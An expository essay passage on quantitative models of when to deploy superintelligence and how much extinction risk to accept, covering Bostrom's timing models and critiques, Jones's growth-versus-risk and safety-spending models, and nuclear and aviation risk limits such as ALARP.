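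E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁.

The first term counts the years she can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk reaches 18.6%. Starting from 50%, that takes 9.4 years. The first year of work cuts the risk from 50% to 45%, a relative increase of 10% in the chance of success, while 2.5% of people die that year. Once the risk is 18.6%, another year would raise the chance of success by only about a further 2.3% in relative terms, slightly less than the share of people who would die during that year.

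Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. From the same 50% risk, Bostrom's table recommends launching at once if safety improves by 1% a year, because waiting buys too little. It recommends 3.9 years at 50% progress a year and just under one year at 99%, because the work is soon done. With no progress at all, the model launches immediately even at a 95% risk, and at 99% it never launches. (For 1% yearly progress the table gives 14.3 years from both 80% and 95% risk. The second entry looks like a misprint, since the formula yields about 31 years.)

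Some readers thought the 1,400 years arbitrary, but even if success made people immortal, the best wait in the 50% example would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1. The prospect of a longer life makes it more important both to live until the launch and for the launch to succeed. One reader was therefore wrong to suggest that a million years would make an immediate launch optimal in the model in almost every case.

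The next refinements change the value assigned to a year of life. The waits in the table below come from Bostrom and assume a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year. The middle column applies his formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait |
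|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year adds less than the one before | 61% | 8.4 years |

Discounting later years delays the launch, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future while the risk of dying in a failed launch is near. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the long life is worth about 33 undiscounted years and the ordinary one about 18, which cuts the 97% threshold by more than half. The threshold therefore depends heavily on a question about what is good, namely whether a year of life matters less merely because it comes later. The best waiting time changes much less, since it depends mainly on how quickly safety improves and how quickly people die.

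The better life would be after the launch, the earlier the best launch date, though only up to a point. With the 3% discount rate, the best wait is 4.1 years if life becomes ten times as good, and would still be about 3.6 years if it became infinitely good. If life after the launch is no better, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If it is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because a person who discounts the future more wants the better life sooner.

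Few people would stake the rest of their lives on a coin flip for twice as many years, which suggests that extra years have diminishing value. Bostrom models this by raising the total amount of good life to the power of 0.74, a figure he takes from health economics. Without discounting, a life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times a life of 40 years, instead of 35 times. This makes the best launch date slightly later and the risk at launch slightly lower. In the table's last case, the risk at launch is still 20.6%.

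The paper argues that giving extra weight to the interests of the worse off brings the launch date forward again, though it gives no figures for this. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and sick may not survive a delay. Poor countries' younger populations do not give them more reason to favour delay, because their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

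However, people can disagree about who counts as worse off. If seventy years make a full life and later years add little, the young have the most to lose, and giving them extra weight would make the best launch date significantly later. Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view. He thinks extra years in old age seem to add little mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now accompany them, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

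### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He therefore separates the time until developers can build AGI from any deliberate pause between then and full deployment.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once researchers have the system, they reduce the remaining risk by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending just as the rate of reduction falls from 25% to 5% a year.

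If decision-makers could also speed up development, the best choice in the model would be to skip the first five years and launch 1.3 years from now at a risk of about 26%, instead of 6.3 years from now at about 20%. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it.

Another version of the model adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk of killing everyone. A system with a 20% risk would pass four times in five, so the tests mostly detect extremely dangerous systems. Decision-makers who initially know only that the risk is between 1% and 99% should launch sooner after passes and later after failures. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average wait after AGI arrives from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk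 at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. The result is a rule for responding to evidence, which helps only if the people in charge are willing to let a failed test delay the launch.

The calculations treat the launch date as something one person can set, and Bostrom warns that real attempts to pause could do more harm than good. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. A pause may also shift work to less scrupulous developers, or into the military if governments exempt national security. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI capabilities may jump when it ends. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism.

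Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he also says that leads are currently a few months at most, which is shorter than many of the pauses his model recommends.

A pause might also never end. One reader worried that following the model would postpone the launch forever, since each year's calculation would be based on a new set of living people with decades ahead of them. That would not happen as long as safety keeps improving, because each year the risk would be lower and the remaining wait a year shorter. The danger Bostrom describes comes from the people who control deployment. If they are always healthy and middle-aged, each generation of them may have its own reasons to wait.

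### Counting people who may never exist

On the impersonal view, delay matters far less. If humanity's future could last a billion years, all equally good, launching a year later forfeits a billionth of it, so the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in a billion. Lowering it by one percentage point would justify waiting ten million years. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which by his own summary shows that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), in a passage that Häggström quotes, he valued cutting that risk by a millionth of a percentage point at no less than a hundred million lives, the expected number saved if 10¹⁶ people are still to come.

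Waiting is still risky on the impersonal view, since a war or an engineered plague might destroy humanity first. Binder's 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs this background risk against the risk of the launch. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than background risk reduces humanity's chance of surviving until then. If h is the yearly background risk of extinction and safety work reduces the launch risk at a proportional rate r per year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to h/(h + r).

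The result resembles Bostrom's formula, with the extinction rate of humanity in place of the death rate of individuals. The death rate is 2.5% a year, but humanity's background risk of extinction is presumably much lower. If it is 0.1% a year and safety improves by 10% a year, the impersonal threshold is about 0.9%, a twentieth of the 18.6% that the person-affecting model gives for the same rate of progress. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait grows from 9.4 years to about 38. A background risk of 0.5% a year would raise the threshold to 4.5%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* expresses surprise at how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should gamble more.

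The gap between the two views comes from the option to delay the launch. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a very high risk could be acceptable on the impersonal view too, provided that humanity had little chance of a long and flourishing future without superintelligence.

Some utilitarians doubt that even the impersonal view favours delay. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation. If its members had lives worth living, a utilitarian who adds up all the good in the universe would have to count them. Suppose the value of such a future is a fraction v of the value of the human one. A failed launch then loses only 1 − v of that value, and the impersonal threshold becomes h/(h + r) divided by 1 − v. If v is 0.9, the threshold in the example rises from 0.9% to 9.4% and the best wait falls from 38 years to about 16. If v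 is 1 or more, there is no reason to delay.

Nobody knows what v is, and utilitarians would disagree about it even if they knew how the AI worked. To value the AI's future, a hedonist would need evidence that the AI feels pleasure, whereas someone who counts satisfied preferences might require only that it get what it wants. If the AI's world contained more suffering than happiness, v would be negative and the threshold would fall below 0.9%. So the impersonal view favours a long delay only if the AI's future would be worth much less than humanity's. Bostrom lists digital minds with moral status among the "arcane" considerations he leaves for later work, and Häggström says he doesn't side with those who would welcome AI as humanity's replacement.

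### Whether the person-affecting view settles the answer in advance

Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), which favours faster AI development, reports that Beff Jezos, a champion of the "effective accelerationism" movement, praised Bostrom's paper, while the critic Émile Torres called much of the thinking behind it abhorrent.

A common complaint was that the central assumption determines the conclusion. If only the lifespans of living people matter, and only AI can extend them greatly, the answer is almost certain to be to gamble. One critic argued that the same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in staking humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. In the first model, even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years was enough to justify risking everyone's life.

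Bostrom replied that he had stated in the title that the paper is about existing people, and that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it might be one element of a fuller view, or one party in a "moral parliament" where several theories share power, and that it is useful to study one element at a time. He also argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever live. His critic agreed that governments don't weigh present and future people equally, but replied that one can care less about future people without being indifferent to extinction. A defender of the paper cited a survey in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly. Neither the survey nor Bostrom's argument about governments shows that people give future generations no weight, as the model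 assumes.

Giving even modest weight to later generations changes the answer. One reader proposed a test in which living people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the first timing model, with a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, accepting that loss delays the launch from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and cuts the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%.

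Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that the paper takes only the person-affecting view "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom tell anyone alarmed by the conclusions that he was only seeing where one perspective leads. Häggström wants him to take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come. Bostrom does write in the paper that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy. But the paper's surgery analogy and nautical slogan are much easier to remember than that disclaimer, and when a reader predicted that people would quote the paper selectively, Bostrom called this plausible.

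People also want things besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, and Bostrom discusses some of these wishes. Grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may prefer an earlier one for their parents', and he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. Häggström answers that this still counts only people alive today, and he cares about later generations too. He also doubts that the average person, offered a lifespan of 1,000 years, would accept even a 1% risk of being killed in an AI apocalypse in 2030. He regards the possible reply that such people are confused about what they really want as a kind of paternalism, and he objects that the paper never mentions consent. Responding to readers with similar complaints, Bostrom conceded that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis he has not yet done. He added that a patient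 can find a study of an operation's risks useful and still make the final decision herself.

Another objection accepts the person-affecting view but disputes the baseline, because medicine might greatly extend life without superintelligence. Critics complained that the paper never estimates how likely this is, though it does calculate how lower death rates would affect the best time to launch. In a scenario where AGI is available now and carries a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years at present death rates. If death rates fell at once to the level that superintelligence is assumed to bring, the best pause in Bostrom's tables would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but said that it has been slow so far.

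The sharpest dispute was over the paper's footnote 21, where the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at the launch. One reader pointed out that the model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have children. The reader concluded that the first option must be at least as bad.

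Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. The later models add some of what it leaves out, such as the diminishing value of extra years. The reader replied that the same comparison applies at lower risks. With a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly progress, the best time to launch in the first timing model is when the risk is still 32%, and few people would agree to kill 32% of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

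Bostrom also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the outcomes are equally good. Many people would agree, but someone who judges choices only by their outcomes can't rely on that distinction. They could use his other reply, that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand. That objection would count against the deal that spares 3% of people. But anyone who gave it enough weight to prefer the other deal would be choosing a 97% chance that nobody survives over the certainty that some people do.

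## Economic models that trade growth against extinction risk

In Bostrom's model, the main benefit of a risky launch is a longer life. Economists have asked how much risk would be worth taking for greater wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a society deciding how many years to run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Jones admits that his figures for the yearly risk are "completely made up". He chooses 10% growth, five times the usual American rate, to be generous about AI's benefits.

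### When to switch the AI off

Let c be consumption per person, with today's level set at 1, and let u(c) be the utility of a year of life at consumption c, with death assigned a utility of zero. The AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a yearly extinction risk δ. After T years of use, consumption is e^(gT) and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies the problem by assuming that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount forever. The society therefore chooses T to maximise e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)).

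Running the AI a little longer raises consumption in proportion to g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one extra unit of consumption. It also risks losing all of u(c), with probability δ. The society should stop when the two are equal, that is, when

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American today, because common estimates value a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000 a year. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the right side is 10. The society should then run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

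How rich that is depends on the curvature of the utility function, meaning how fast extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard form,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1,

where γ is the curvature and ū is a constant, set so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3.

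| Curvature | Consumption at switch-off | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when consumption c has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With γ = 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of 11/7, or about 1.6.

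If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society should never switch the AI on. The highest yearly risk at which any use is worthwhile is 10%/6, or about 1.7%, whatever the curvature γ. Curvature affects only how long the society should keep using the AI.

Growth also stops in this model once the AI is turned off, which overstates the benefit of using it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly extinction risk, this change shortens the optimal time to use the AI from 37 years to 15 and lowers the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

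### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. A society decides once whether to adopt AI, and the whole extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption, so the model gives a single cutoff for that risk, like the break-even probability. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate and one that immediately makes consumption infinite, an extreme version of what some economists call a singularity.

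| Curvature | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, infinite wealth is worth only a 7.1% risk of extinction because utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. If the economy would otherwise stand still, the cutoff would be one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would close half of the gap between 6 and 7 anyway, once later years are discounted, which halves the cutoff.

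The value of longer lives has no such upper limit. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year on top of the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5% and makes the future worth a third more. That alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction, even if AI added nothing to consumption. As Jones puts it, gains in mortality are "in the same units" as existential risk. The cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 in the last column therefore come mostly from the assumed medical gains, and they depend on the guess that an AI able to speed up growth would also double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

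### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much it is worth spending to make it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP.

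How much to spend also depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of this removable risk, lowering the total to 0.75%. Even though spending reduces the risk so little, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This counts only people now alive. Including one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

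Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2% and varying the other assumptions too. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't show how likely each case is. But the advice to spend much more than at present holds across a wide range of inputs. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and put it at 1% of American GDP or more, over $310 billion a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones said that spending a third of that was straightforward to justify.

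Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending on prevention, whereas arguments from the value of all future generations would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so a democratic government could not use them. People who disagree about future generations can therefore agree that current spending is too low. It is harder for them to agree on a cutoff for adopting AI, because the cutoff in Jones's second model ranges from under 1% to over 99% depending on the assumptions.

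### What the models count as good

Welfare in Jones's models depends only on consumption and years of life, not on whether people govern themselves, whether they agreed to the risk, or whether the new wealth goes to a few of them. The models use the average American's consumption and value of life for everyone, although people with different incomes would choose differently. With γ = 2 and a 1% yearly risk, someone who consumes twice the American average would never switch the AI on, while someone who consumes half the average would run it for over 11 years and accept a total risk of about 11%. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones told SIEPR that poor countries might therefore be more willing to gamble than rich ones, and that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

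The number of future people makes no difference in the first model, because a larger population increases the gain from growth and the loss from extinction equally, but it matters a lot in the second. Suppose AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2. If the planner gives much more weight to the future, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future that extra weight raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. This is because fewer deaths with an unchanged birth rate make the population grow faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future cares a great deal about that. Jones finds that the result doesn't depend on endless population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, a planner who doesn't discount the future at all will still accept a 50% risk of extinction.

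These figures are far above the 0.9% from the earlier deployment model, in which humanity weighs the risk of a launch against its background risk of extinction. In that model humanity can wait for a safer launch, whereas Jones's planner must adopt AI now or never. Jones concedes that waiting may be better while the risk is still falling, and says his calculation applies once the risk can fall no further.

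The deployment model also avoids the question of curvature, because it aims only to maximise the chance that humanity achieves its full potential. It treats every success as equally good and gives no weight to what people enjoy or suffer beforehand. If the background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, humanity will eventually die out without superintelligence, so under this goal it should launch at some point, however dangerous the system remains. The model also shows how safety research could backfire. A government that fears destruction in a war might put its own background risk at 1% a year, which would make it willing to launch at a risk of about 9% if safety improves by 10% a year. If someone publishes a technique that cuts the launch risk from 15% to 5%, that government will launch at once. This may leave the world in more danger than before if a more patient developer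 would otherwise have finished a much safer system first.

Jones's models treat extinction as no worse than the sum of the deaths and the lost future years. They therefore rate a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, the same equivalence that Bostrom's readers criticized. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse than this, and that modeling it that way could lower the cutoffs.

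The models also leave out the outcomes between success and extinction. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, objects that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people and doesn't explain what it would gain by doing so. He argues that even an AI indifferent to human welfare might, if patient, take only part of what people produce, as a prudent autocrat does, because taking everything would leave less to take later. This depends on people still producing something that the AI can't get with fewer resources on its own. If he is right, a failed launch might leave people alive but poor and subject to the AI. Judging how bad that is would require a view about autonomy as well as consumption.

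### Whether anyone can measure curvature

Economists estimate γ from behaviour, such as how much insurance people buy, how much they save, and what extra return they demand for holding shares instead of safer bonds. But these choices involve modest changes in consumption, where different values of γ lead to similar decisions. Suppose a woman is offered a coin flip that will cut her consumption by 10% if she loses. She should accept if winning would raise it by at least 11.1% if γ is 1, or 12.5% if γ is 2. In Jones's first model, the same change in γ lowers the risk of human extinction that is optimal to accept from 33% to 4%. Her answer also only shows how she values consumption near its present level, whereas the result for the logarithmic case, where γ is 1, depends on the value of consumption at 55 times that level.

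The formula also gives strange results for the poor. With γ = 2, utility falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and with γ = 3, at about $11,000. Billions of people live on less than that, and taken literally, the formula implies that they would be better off dead. Jones mentions a reason to doubt the formula at low incomes, which is that anyone would give up a year's consumption to stay alive and consume it. The function may describe middle-income Americans well enough, but that is a weak basis for a decision that affects everyone.

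In Jones's model, curvature covers only consumption, and a separate estimate sets the value of a year of life, so Jones does not derive the value of survival from gambles over money. But that estimate has a similar weakness. Economists infer the value of a life largely from the extra pay that workers want for slightly more dangerous jobs. A value of $10 million means that someone would pay about $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. That risk is very different from a one-in-three chance that a person dies along with her children and everyone she knows.

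Jones treats γ as partly a matter of judgement. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. He finds this "unappealing", and notes that much of the economics literature also concentrates on values above 1. Rejecting a value of γ because of what it implies about extinction is reasonable, but the parameter used to determine how much extinction risk to accept then depends partly on a moral judgement about extinction.

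### The case for writing the assumptions down

Economists can answer that every argument about AI risk relies on such assumptions, and that a model at least makes them explicit. Anyone who disagrees with Jones's value for γ, or his treatment of future people, can change it and see how the results change, as was done in the extension with ordinary growth. Jones says he wants to show how the answer varies with the set-up, not to give an exact answer, and he told SIEPR that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive.

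*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a model that helped settle a dispute over what to do with old offshore oil platforms in California. Oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies had argued about it for decades. The model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved then agreed on one plan, which became law. They had far better evidence about oil platforms than anyone has about superintelligence, and a mistake would not have caused human extinction. Still, the example shows that people with very different interests can use a model to find out what they disagree about.

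The economics writer Nicholas Decker is more sceptical. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says that for a utilitarian, whether to accept the risk is "simply a matter of what parameters you believe" about the chance of extinction and the quality of life with and without AGI, so a utilitarian "can't categorically say anything at all". This goes slightly too far, since some conclusions hold over a wide range of parameters. In Jones's first model, a yearly risk of 2% is too high at any curvature from 1 upwards. But Decker is right that the possible answers vary widely, and several of the parameters he says could change the answer have to be chosen by deciding what is good, because they aren't matters of fact. They include whether the number of people matters, whether an AI's experiences count, and whether never existing is bad or merely neutral.

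Decker would develop AGI even at a substantial risk of extinction. He argues that everyone now alive will die anyway, so extinction only changes when they die, and he thinks most living people would accept some risk in return for immortality. One reader objected that if only living people matter, the timing of their deaths matters a great deal. A 30-year-old killed by an AI next year loses about half a century of life, and Jones and Bostrom weigh that loss against the gain in their calculations.

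## Numerical risk limits borrowed from nuclear power and aviation

Regulators of nuclear power stations and aircraft have used numerical limits on risk for decades without first agreeing on the curvature of utility or the value of future generations. In Britain, the risk from a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, and "broadly acceptable" if the chance is below one in a million. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration advises that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues cite both examples when they ask what AI companies and their regulators could learn from other industries.

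The aviation limit is a thousandth of the lower nuclear figure, but it applies per hour and the nuclear figures apply per year. An aircraft that flew for all 8,760 hours of a year could have up to a 1 in 114,000 chance of such a failure, which is about midway between the two British figures. The unit would matter just as much for AI. If people held a billion conversations a day with a model, a limit of one in a billion per conversation would allow an average of one catastrophe a day.

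### How Britain chose its nuclear limits

In 1986 a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's industrial safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk is tolerable. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). It called a risk tolerable if people will live with it for the sake of some benefit, as long as someone keeps it under control and reduces it where possible. It reserved the word "acceptable" for risks that people will take more or less as they are.

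HSE first set a limit for workers at a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year, which it observed was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and demolition workers, faced more. HSE judged that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower and set it at 1 in 10,000 a year, which happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. For the lower limit it chose 1 in a million a year, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, because a risk of that size doesn't change how people behave.

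A later inquiry, into a new station at Hinkley Point, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted this as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because engineers could broadly achieve it, and kept 1 in 10,000 as the most anyone should tolerate from any large industrial plant. So the limits come from existing risks, a rounded judgement that the public deserves ten times more protection than workers, and what engineers can achieve.

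Between the upper and lower limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This means paying for every further precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE quotes a court that described the test as weighing the risk against the sacrifice of money, time or trouble. Suppose a £1 million valve would prevent 0.2 expected deaths over a plant's life, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is £400,000, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the valve. If a cost had to be at least three times the benefit to count as grossly disproportionate, ALARP would require the valve, because it costs only 2.5 times the benefit. But there is no official ratio. HSE's *ALARP SPC 9* (2025) explains that the disproportion must always be gross, but that the guidelines don't define "gross" and instead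 suggest looking at what others did in comparable circumstances. HSE expects operators to spend proportionately more when the risk is close to the upper limit.

Most regulators elsewhere seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Koessler and colleagues suggest that this may be why one in a million a year is such a common limit on the risk to an individual. Limits vary much more for accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, one British standard for transporting dangerous substances allows a yearly probability of one in a million, while a Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels allows at most one in a billion.

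Shipping regulators are among the few that have used systematic cost-benefit analysis. They took aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and calculated its benefit per expected death, using company revenue to measure benefit. They then applied the same ratio to ships. Suppose the ratio were $1 billion per death. An AI company with revenue of $50 billion a year would then be allowed 50 expected deaths a year, the same expected toll as a 1 in 160 million yearly chance of killing everyone alive. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would leave out many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances. The method would also let a company take more risk just because it sold more.

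### Which parts rest on outcomes

ALARP is close to consequence-based reasoning, since it weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents. But it gives extra weight to safety. One could defend this by its outcomes, for instance because operators tend to underestimate risks, or on the ground that people who impose risks on others owe them more than an equal weighing of costs and harms.

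The upper limit is harder to derive from outcomes. A plant might save 50 lives a year by replacing a dirtier one, but expose ten neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 5,000. The expected number of deaths among the neighbours is 0.002 a year, far fewer than the lives saved, yet the British limit would forbid the plant. HSE also holds that operators must meet certain basic standards even if doing so puts them out of business, and it stresses that people do not choose to bear industrial risks. A consequentialist could still accept the limit as a rule that works well in general. Similarly, Koessler and colleagues think that guidance telling regulators to ignore benefits once a risk is above the limit applies when a regulator uses the limit, but that regulators should always count benefits when setting it.

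The fact that people already tolerate a risk is weak evidence that they should. Drivers benefit from driving and can choose to drive less, whereas a plant's neighbours may gain little from it and be unable to move. If the roads are more dangerous than they ought to be, a limit based on traffic deaths will be too lax. HSE leaves the final judgement to "the people who have to bear the risks", through public discussion, elected bodies and the courts, rather than treating such comparisons as decisive. Similarly, the UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends both cost-benefit analysis and steps to find out what worries people and why.

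This approach has been popular. HSE received over 150 responses when it extended the approach beyond nuclear power in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), and none identified an area where the proposed criteria would create difficulties. But the regulators were mostly concerned with deaths among living people in one country. They didn't have to decide how much to value future generations, because the answer made little difference to where they set the limits.

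### When the possible loss is everyone

If a disaster would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. Under the British limits on individual risk, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 would therefore be just tolerable, even though it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year. A risk of 1 in a million would be broadly acceptable, with 8,000 expected deaths a year, the toll that troubled Häggström. Limits on individual risk don't take into account how many people are exposed to the same danger.

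For this reason many regulators also limit societal risk, the risk that a single event will kill many people. Under the Dutch nuclear rule, an accident that kills 10 × N people may have a yearly probability of at most

10⁻⁵/N².

One numerical risk limit allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of ten deaths, a 1 in 10 million chance of 100 deaths and a 1 in a billion chance of 1,000 deaths. If only the expected number of deaths mattered, the permitted probability would fall tenfold each time the death toll rose tenfold. It falls a hundredfold because the rule treats one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. Britain's Health and Safety Executive says this attitude is common because a large accident also disrupts society and raises questions of public accountability.

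For eight billion deaths, the Dutch formula gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year. Ord and his colleagues' argument about flawed analyses implies that no safety analysis could show a risk to be that low. The formula was presumably never meant for human extinction, but the British lower limit on individual risk is more than 10¹⁶ times higher, so borrowing from the nuclear industry would leave the limit on extinction risk almost entirely undecided.

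ALARP has the opposite problem, since it would hardly ever let a company stop adding precautions. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people is worth $80 billion. Yet British regulators stop asking for further precautions once a risk falls to one in a million a year. That limit makes sense for a plant with 5,000 neighbours, where removing the risk would prevent 0.005 expected deaths a year, worth $50,000, but not for a risk to everyone on Earth.

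At higher risks, the sums become implausibly large. If cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% is worth $100,000 per person, which is Jones's figure, it is worth $800 trillion worldwide. Even if each life is valued at only $1 million, the cut is worth $80 trillion, a large part of the world's yearly output. ALARP would therefore require almost any precaution that was likely to work.

It is less clear whether ALARP could require a company not to deploy at all. ALARP usually applies to a plant that someone is going to run, and concerns how safely to run it. If holding an AI system back counts as a precaution, its cost includes everything the system would have achieved, and the test becomes the break-even calculation with extra weight on safety. Suppose the cost of holding back must be more than *k* times the expected loss it prevents before the company may deploy. The break-even probability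 is then

p* = 1/(1 + k × loss/gain).

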